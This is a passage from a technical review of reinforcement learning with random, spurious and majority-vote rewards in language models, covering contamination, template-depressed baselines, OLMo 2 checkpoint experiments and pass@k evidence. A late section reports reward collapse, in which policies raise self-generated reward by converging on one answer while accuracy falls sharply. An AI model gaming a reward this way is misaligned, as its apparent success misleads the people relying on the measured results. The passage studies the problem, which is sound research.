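| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. Accuracy on stable problems barely changed. When the researchers kept the training changes only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on Minerva Math was 46%, slightly below the original model's. These layers contribute to the gain but can't produce it alone.

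The original model's 78% is odd, because the leaked problems are supposed to be ones it got wrong. A different prompt or random sampling could explain this. Either way, the original model could already solve many of the problems that the researchers treat as newly recalled. The "leaked" label also covers problems that the model began to get right for another reason, such as a better answer format. Minerva Math is also a doubtful example of contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. The researchers chose it partly because scores on it rose sharply under spurious rewards, which is the effect they were trying to explain.

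In another experiment, they scaled the activations of a few MLP neurons up or down while the model was answering. At layer 18, scaling them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4. On LiveMathBench, scaling had no consistent effect. The layer 18 changes are small compared with the roughly 20 points that spurious rewards add on MATH-500. At many of the model's other 27 layers, scores also vary by 5 points or more between settings, with no clear order.

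Another difficulty is that the researchers favoured neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could help even if the model had memorised nothing. Strengthening them had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which is evidence against this explanation, but the model solves so few of those problems that slightly promoting the correct answer may not change the results.

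A later version of the test weakens the neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flags a problem as likely to involve recall. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems, so their scores could not change. The classifier separates old problems from new ones, but 60 of the 79 flagged answers stayed correct after the neurons were weakened.

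Interventions like these can show that certain activations help to produce an answer, but not that the answer came from memory, since a model that works out an answer also needs activations to express it. One of the paper's main examples asks for $a+b$ when the solution of $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ has the form $a < x < b$. The correct answer is 4. In a run where the model wrongly answered 3, its later layers still promoted "4", which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a memorised answer. But 4 also appears in the model's working, as the right-hand side after dividing by 2. Applying the same interventions to unseen problems of similar difficulty would help to distinguish recall from calculation.

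The results also vary between models. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked problems from 39.5% to 2.6%, a much larger effect than in the 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B could complete memorised problems, but copying its activations gave a pattern closer to Llama's and OLMo's.

### Starting scores that are too low

A chat template is the fixed set of markers and instructions that presents a question as a message from a user. Assistant models are trained with one, while base models see mostly plain text in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured models on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, with and without their official templates. The last column shows how the same models responded to training in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

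| Model | Without template | With template | Response to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | Gains from every reward |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | Gains from every reward except random |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | Little gain, even from correct rewards |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | Little gain, even from correct rewards |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | No gain from spurious rewards |

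Spurious rewards helped the two models whose scores fell by more than 20 points with the template, and did little for the three whose scores fell by less than 5. This is what we would expect if spurious rewards mainly help a model recover from an unsuitable prompt. But five models are too few to be conclusive, and the two Qwen assistants had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

The size of the gains also fits a mismeasured baseline. Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is close to the untrained model's score with the template, and removing the template raises that score to 72.2%. Training with random rewards took the model to 70.8%, and training with incorrect labels took it to 73.5%. Majority votes took it to 76.5% and the correct answer key to 78.5%, so only these two runs finished more than two points above the untrained model's best score.

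Even a meaningless prompt can produce most of the gain. In Spurious Rewards, Shao and colleagues report that mock Latin placeholder text from the LaTeX command `\lipsum` beat the default prompt by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards added. It also beat the prompts from two other research projects.

Chandak and colleagues found similar problems in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they checked, including *Spurious Rewards*. These papers reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own reports or in standardised evaluations, and some of the trained models scored lower than the original models did when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues put the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 at 64.3%. Measured against that score, random rewards would have added about 6 points and rewards based on the correct answers about 14.

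These comparisons take the starting score from one evaluation and the final score from another. A better prompt or answer parser might raise the trained model's score too, which would restore some of the gain. Some of the official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair. The direct test is to give the original and trained models the same prompts, including the best one known for each, and compare their best scores.

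### How the prompt hides memorised answers

A low baseline and memorised answers may be parts of the same explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 20.2% of MATH-500 with the chat template and 53.6% without it. This is partly because the template presents the fragment as a finished message to answer rather than text to continue. Still, training that counteracts the template could restore recall of memorised answers along with ordinary problem-solving.

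The AIME results support this combined explanation. Removing the template raised the untrained model's score, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, from 11.5% to 18.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. Spurious rewards also helped more on the 2024 problems, where the model had more lost accuracy to recover. Much of that accuracy seems to have come from memorisation. Given only the first 40% of each problem and no template, the model scored 14.2% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025.

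### Random rewards as a contamination check

If random rewards bring out memorised answers, they might also reveal whether a model has memorised a benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on the successors to OLMo 2, uses them this way. The institute had filtered its training data to remove problems that overlapped with its benchmarks. It then trained the base model with coin-toss rewards, and scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell. The report takes this as evidence that the filtering worked. With correct rewards, the same base model improved a lot within a few hundred steps, so the lack of gains was not due to an ineffective training setup.

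The check can give false positives, so a gain doesn't prove that a model has seen the benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the source of the OLMo 2 results on generated arithmetic, also found large gains in later checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's training.

Training with random rewards to test for contamination can also miss it, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest. Simple prompts may make this more likely. *Olmo 3* found that they worked much better than standard templates for its base model, and used them in these experiments. If a model can already recall memorised answers with a simple prompt, those answers count towards its starting score, and training with random rewards can raise the score only a little further.

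One way to measure a contamination test's sensitivity is to run it on a model known to have seen the problems. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) does this with a different test, which cuts off a model's reasoning and checks how often it still gives the right answer. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which had trained on MATH's training problems, answered 22.1% of a sample of them correctly, against a reference score of 17.0%. The test detected contamination with 99.2% confidence. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, which concerns the benchmarks' test problems. The random-reward check would be more convincing if it also detected a known case like this one.

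## Experiments that compare checkpoints of the same model

Most evidence on random rewards comes from finished models such as Qwen2.5-Math, whose training data is not public. Comparing Qwen with Llama doesn't isolate a cause, because the two differ in both architecture and data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao et al.) compares saved checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2 7B. The checkpoints have the same architecture and parameter count, and the Allen Institute for AI has documented the training data used between them. If random rewards start to help at a particular checkpoint, researchers can look up what data the model was trained on since the previous one.

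Mao and colleagues also generated their own arithmetic word problems from templates. In one, Victor buys 3 pages at $8 each, pays $84 and is owed change. A model may have been trained on many similar problems, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answer to this one.

### Three stages of response

OLMo 2 7B was pretrained on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then mid-trained on 50 billion tokens of selected text. Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. They trained each one for 500 steps, with one problem and four responses per step, and tested it on 200 other problems. They repeated this four times with correct rewards and eight times with rewards decided by coin toss. The table shows accuracy at five checkpoints.

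| Checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% | 3.0% | 1.5–4.0% |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion (end) | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 2.0–13.0% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 2.5–77.5% |
| Mid-training, 50 billion (end) | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 0–23.5% |

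Mao and colleagues sort the checkpoints into three stages. "Dormant" checkpoints, which include those up to 462 billion tokens, respond to neither correct nor random rewards. "Receptive" checkpoints respond only to correct rewards, which first produced large gains at 839 billion tokens. "Autodidactic" checkpoints can also improve with random rewards, starting with the first mid-training checkpoint. They write that this order follows from a proof that correct rewards help at least as much as random ones. However, their proof only compares random rewards with other methods that don't use correct answers, so the order is observed, not proven.

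The timing depends on the task. Correct rewards raised the 462-billion-token checkpoint's accuracy on questions about where invented people live from 3.0% to about 97%, but did little for its arithmetic. The timing may also depend on the prompt. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that correct rewards could improve a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although some runs failed. Its evaluation prompts included eight worked examples because such early checkpoints can't reliably follow instructions. Mao and colleagues gave no examples, so some of their dormant checkpoints may have had arithmetic skills that the prompt didn't bring out. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced only limited gains in weakly pretrained chess models.

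Two other models partly follow the same order. SmolLM2-1.7B began to respond to correct rewards at the last of four checkpoints and never responded much to random ones. OLMo 3 7B responded to correct rewards by the end of pretraining, but random rewards raised its average score only at the end of mid-training, from 30.0% to 47.7%.

### Best runs and average runs

The average gain of 26.8 points early in OLMo 2's mid-training came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four finished between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

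The 96 mid-training runs with random rewards gained about 3.7 points on average, but more of them ended below their starting accuracy (56) than above it (39). The clearest change from pretraining to mid-training is in the spread of results. None of the 200 pretraining runs with random rewards finished at 50% accuracy or higher, while 15 of the 96 mid-training runs did.

Many gains also disappeared before training ended. Accuracy reached 50% at some point in 35 of the mid-training runs, but fewer than half of them finished at or above that level. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. One run's accuracy fell from 90.5% at step 100 to 3.0% by the end.

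The paper's charts mostly show the best run at each checkpoint, which makes random rewards look more useful than they are. Identifying that run requires an answer key. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs can provide as much as three bits of information about the correct answers ($\log_2 8 = 3$), and even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

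### Identical responses and identical rewards

Chen and colleagues linked stronger models' gains to their fewer wrong responses. Mao and colleagues removed this difference by training two checkpoints on the same responses. The checkpoints were the last from pretraining and the first from mid-training, here called the pretrained and mid-trained checkpoints. Mao and colleagues generated a set of responses with each checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same coin tosses. They ran each of the four combinations of checkpoint and response set 16 times.

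| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-trained checkpoint gained more on average from either set. Both checkpoints were rewarded for exactly the same mistakes, so the gap must come from how training on the same material changes each checkpoint, rather than from the number of rewarded mistakes.

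The evidence that the mid-trained checkpoint changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more. When both learned from the pretrained checkpoint's responses, the mid-trained one had the smaller gain in 9 of the 16 pairs. Without the run that reached 80.0%, its average gain drops from 4.5 points to 0.4. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-trained checkpoint's accuracy changed more, whether up or down, after training on the pretrained checkpoint's responses.

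The scoring method matters even more. If a response has no clearly marked answer, the scorer takes its last number. Some checkpoints answer the question, then add another question and start answering it, so the scorer takes the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after an added question, the pretrained checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-trained checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%.

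With this scoring, the two checkpoints still respond differently. The mid-trained one improves to 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on which model's responses it learns from, and the pretrained one falls to 28.8% or 21.2%. But the mid-trained checkpoint now starts lower, and random rewards only bring it close to the pretrained one's starting score. The result also changes the interpretation of the receptive stage, because nearly half of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining could come from learning to stop after the answer.

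However, random rewards did not teach the answer format requested in the prompt, which was the final answer on a separate line after four hash signs. All 15 mid-training runs that finished at 50% or higher fall below 50% if only answers in that format count, and 11 of them fall to zero.

### Training on random tokens

Mao and colleagues then changed the training prompts to see which features of the prompts matter for training. They started from the final mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and always tested the trained model on real arithmetic problems. Every prompt except those in the last row of the table kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning.

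| Training prompt | Runs | Best run | Mean | Gained over 10 points | Finished at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| General-knowledge questions | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

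A model can therefore improve at arithmetic without seeing an arithmetic problem during training. The instruction seems to matter more. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test in all 32 runs, even though, by one measure, training changed the model's weights slightly more than it did with the instruction. A likely reason is that updates on meaningless prompts change how the model continues meaningless text but have little effect on how it answers maths questions.

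Here too, the instruction mainly increased the spread of results. Accuracy changed by more than 10 points in half of the runs with the instruction and in none without it. Average accuracy with the instruction still fell below the starting score. Four runs with the instruction had large gains and none without it did, but this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.125$). The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because Mao and colleagues removed digits and words such as "solve" from the prompts without the instruction.

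Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. With the instruction, four of eight runs gained more than 10 points, and one reached 91.5%. Scores stayed between 43% and 51% without the instruction. One Llama-3.1-8B run reached 64.0%, but the model's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The paper attributes the difference to the breadth of the prompts, but the two sets also differ in size, so the model saw each mathematics prompt far more often.

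### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use these results to argue for a new measure, which they call reachability. It is the highest average performance that any allowed training method can reach from a given checkpoint:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; E\big[\text{performance after applying } \mathcal{A} \text{ to } \theta_0 \text{ within budget } B\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the checkpoint, $\mathcal{A}$ is a training method from a list fixed in advance, and the average is over the randomness of training. Current accuracy measures only the answers a model gives now. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from one and 55.0% from the other.

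Random rewards are meant to measure reachability without teaching the task. Researchers often test what a model knows by training a small classifier on its internal activations, but the classifier may learn the task from its labels. Random rewards avoid this problem because they don't depend on the answer key. Replacing the key while keeping the same random draws would leave every step of the training run unchanged.

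The average gain from random rewards is only a lower bound on what training without correct answers could achieve, and often a weak one. The two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached the same final average, 3.0%, with random rewards, even though they differed when trained with correct rewards. At the end of mid-training, the average gain was negative, which is a weaker bound than the zero gain from not training at all.

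### Contamination, clipping and model strength

Memorised answers can't explain these gains, because the problems were newly generated. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found little benefit on its own generated arithmetic problems, but those had long decimal answers. Mao and colleagues instead used short word problems that the model could already solve sometimes.

A single run can show a large gain without clipping. The experiment with identical responses had no clipping, and in the other main experiments only about 0.24% of steps had any token outside the clipping limits. The wide spread and small average gain resemble the random drift expected without clipping. These runs made one update per batch, though, while Shao and colleagues made eight, so clipping could still explain their more consistent gains.

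Starting accuracy poorly predicts which checkpoints benefit. The largest average gain came from a mid-training checkpoint that started at 13.5%, and the largest average loss from one that started at 19.0%. A model that already answers well may have more accuracy to lose. When Clay and colleagues used random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts to train an OLMo 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. The OLMo 3 checkpoint that improved in Mao and colleagues' runs started at 30.0% on an easier set of problems, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

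### Whether the mid-training data explains the change

Random rewards began to produce large gains at the point in OLMo 2's training when the Allen Institute changed the data. About a fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's mid-training text was mathematics, including GSM8K's training problems and billions of tokens of synthetic problems in a similar style. The learning-rate schedule also changed, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison includes both changes.

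OLMo 2's developers partly separated the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the new data while choosing the mid-training data. When they lowered the learning rate but kept the pretraining data, accuracy on a sample of GSM8K fell from 28.5% to 27.0%. When they also switched to better web text and added mathematics, it rose to 52.0%. The data seems to explain most of the improvement in accuracy, but nobody has tested these versions with random rewards.

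Mathematics data probably isn't the whole explanation. On the questions about invented people, the best score from a run with random rewards rose from 26.5% at the end of pretraining to 81.0% at the first mid-training checkpoint. The mid-training text also included many questions with answers and other instruction data, which could have helped with any task written as an instruction. OLMo 3 doesn't settle the question, because its mid-training mix contained similar material. *Olmo 3* lists two synthetic mathematics collections that made up 10.7% and 5.6% of the mix.

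There is more direct evidence that data from earlier training stages can change how a model responds to correct rewards. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many difficult problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when the model had seen some of these problems but not mastered them. A similar experiment with random rewards could start from OLMo 2's last pretraining checkpoint and run mid-training twice, once with the mathematics data and once without it.

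## Measurements of whether training adds ability or draws out existing behaviour

Gains from random rewards must come from abilities the model already had. Correct rewards carry information about which answers are right, so they could also add new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether they do, or whether they mainly make models use existing abilities more reliably.

### Making the two claims testable

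Both claims are about how a trained model differs from its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. Training elicits an ability if the model becomes more reliable on problems that the base model already solves occasionally. Training adds an ability if the model starts solving problems that the base model almost never solves, even in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If training only elicits existing abilities, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at a large k, such as 256, stays flat.

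The definition uses "almost never" because a language model gives every possible response some probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The number of attempts determines how small a chance the test can detect. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 256 attempts will fail in about 8% of tests. Correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past its best of 16 responses on generated arithmetic, but this is only weak evidence of new ability because 16 attempts reveal much less than 256.

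Pass@k also differs from Mao and colleagues' reachability, which concerns what further training could get from a checkpoint.

### Base models catch up after many attempts

The best-known evidence that training draws out existing behaviour comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

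| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model's accuracy on new problems (pass@1) had almost tripled, but it could solve about 43 fewer of them within 256 attempts (pass@256) than the base model could. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, while the next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Higher pass@1 doesn't always come with lower pass@256, though. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@1 on new problems rose to 28.0% and pass@256 ended at 69.7%, slightly above the base model's.

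Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in Llama-3.1-8B, in larger Qwen models, and in coding and visual problems. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Their results support the claim that training added few newly solved problems, but not their stronger conclusion that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths. The direct evidence about reasoning paths comes from only two AIME problems, where the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high average probability per token. That average could be high even if a solution included one crucial step that the base model would almost never take.

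Pass@k can rise when a model learns something new. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it scored a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

### Lucky guesses

At large k, guessing also raises pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts and would almost always solve it within 8,192. Verifier errors have the same effect on any benchmark, since a checker that accepts one wrong response in 1,000 will mark nearly every problem as solved given enough attempts.

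Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as it usually does. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon produced solutions with sound reasoning, and training brought no improvement on Minerva Math.

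The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each response, which reduces random errors but wouldn't correct a consistent bias against the base model's writing style.

Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 clear cases for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's successes. The crossover in coding is further evidence, because a model can rarely guess a program that passes every test, although weak tests accept some wrong programs.

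Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time. As a test for sound reasoning, the answer checker then has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so $J = 0.6$. Sound reasoning gets a higher average advantage and becomes more common. In their training run, though, accuracy on the easier training problems approached 100% after 180 steps while a substantial share of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. The argument does not establish whether the base model could already produce the sound solutions.

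### Problems gained and lost

A model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@k falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Wu and colleagues counted both gains and losses, mostly using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. The OLMo 2 row covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
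|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL, an Nvidia project, uses unusually long training on varied tasks to extend what a model can solve, and it succeeded on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model still led the base model at the largest number of attempts. On others, it was only more reliable. For example, it solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. Of ProRL v2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

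Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A problem that a model solves 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of yielding no success in 256 attempts, so two tests of the same model would also show some gains and losses. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were more common in every model. Lucky guesses by the base model could explain some of this imbalance in mathematics.

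Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to training too long on problems the model can already solve. A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 99.4%, so further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the policy's responses less varied. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

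Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Their method gives failures a reward of −1, which presumably steers the model away from approaches that don't work. This is good evidence that the training recipe causes part of the usual loss in the range of problems a model can solve, and that a different recipe can extend that range.

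*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall on problems the base model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so the policy can settle on a wrong approach before training has rewarded the right one.

Training only on wrong labels also lowered pass@k below the base model's, so a drop in pass@k is weak evidence of whether the rewards were correct.

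### Long solutions built from familiar steps

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data most base models were pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. It controls how many arithmetic operations each problem needs and counts a response as correct only if every step is right.

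One model was pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 on problems of that length, but not its pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved. By the definition above, this is new ability, and neither lucky guesses nor contamination can explain it. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect.

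Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. Another experiment changed the setting of the stories, for example from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over to the new setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded once the share reached 1%, even though those examples covered only the simplest problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for gains on longer problems. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the solution is

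$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002$$

and pass@256 is about 0.6%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

and pass@256 is practically 100%. Each step was already familiar, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach. Elicitation at the level of steps can therefore add ability at the level of whole problems, so some of the disagreement is about which level to measure.

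Evidence from a model's internal representations suggests that training draws out existing behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the final output distribution but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Training could still produce new solutions to long problems, since better choices among familiar steps might be enough.

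### One training example

If training mainly draws out existing behaviour, it should need little outside information. Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with a correct answer raised its MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on the full set of correct answers.

A model can't learn the algebra, geometry and probability in MATH-500 from one answer, so nearly all of this gain must come from elicitation. Much of it also reflects the low starting score. The trained model reached 75.4%, while the untrained model scored 72.2% in another evaluation without its chat template. The result is better evidence of how easily this model's score rises than of what a model can learn from a large set of correct answers.

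### Majority vote as the label

Test-time reinforcement learning uses no outside answers. For each test question, the model writes many responses, and the most common answer becomes the label. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

At the start of that training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight responses give 3, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 20. The majority label is 3, so the two responses that match it are wrongly rewarded. The other six are also wrong but get no reward, so six of the eight rewards are correct. When the label is right, all eight rewards are correct. The 8% of rewards that were wrong therefore all came from the 63% of problems with wrong labels, where about 13% of rewards were wrong.

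This figure overstates the quality of the rewards, because most of the correct rewards on mislabelled problems are zeros. Every response that earns a reward on such a problem is wrong. GRPO also gives these responses extra weight. In the example, each response with the answer 3 gets an advantage of +1.73. If six of the eight responses had given that answer, each would have got only +0.58.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that answers are usually correct when most samples agree and unreliable when agreement is moderate. GRPO updates the model most strongly when agreement is moderate, which is when the label is least certain. Replacing GRPO's advantages with fixed ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score after training from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024. The AIME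 gain amounts to between one and two problems.

The method sometimes works outside the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, but Shao and colleagues often saw no gain in non-Qwen models. Both groups trained their models on the test questions. A majority label can be correct only if the model already produces the right answer, so on questions with correct labels, the method begins by eliciting what the model can already do.

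### Long runs on self-generated rewards

A policy can earn the maximum reward from majority voting by always giving the same answer, even if it is wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, He and colleagues tested several rewards that models compute from their own outputs. On training sets of normal size, all of these rewards eventually caused a collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

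Training can also damage a model without lowering its average accuracy. Lin and colleagues, also cited in the survey, followed individual problems during majority-vote training. Across three models combined, the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and started solving only 0.7%, yet pass@1 held steady or improved. This can happen if the models rarely solved the lost problems before training. If a model had solved them 5% of the time, losing them all would lower pass@1 by only about 1.1 points, which a gain of 1.4 points on the remaining problems would offset.

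A little outside information can prevent a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, training with a Lean proof check on the majority answer did about as well as training with the correct answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 over nine benchmarks.

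### What small Qwen models show about frontier training

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies use Qwen, few go beyond 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey found no training studies of verifier error in long agentic tasks. Several of the pass@k comparisons include Llama, OLMo or Phi models, but none of their trained models has more than 32 billion parameters.

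The training runs are also short by the standards of large developers. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 responses, while the 10,400-step run that DeepSeek described in January 2025 used about 5.3 million. More training could widen a model's range, as ProRL's developers intended, or narrow it further, as happened between steps 150 and 450 in the Yue run.

Whatever a model's size, a higher pass@1 alone doesn't show that it has gained a new ability. The reliability of individual steps also compounds over a long solution in models of any size, which gives a reason to expect new abilities wherever training makes those steps more reliable.

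In these studies, short training runs on small models mostly drew out existing behaviour, although training could add ability with the right choice of problems. We can't infer from these results how much ability frontier training adds, because a larger model trained for longer on more varied tasks might go beyond the range of its base model.
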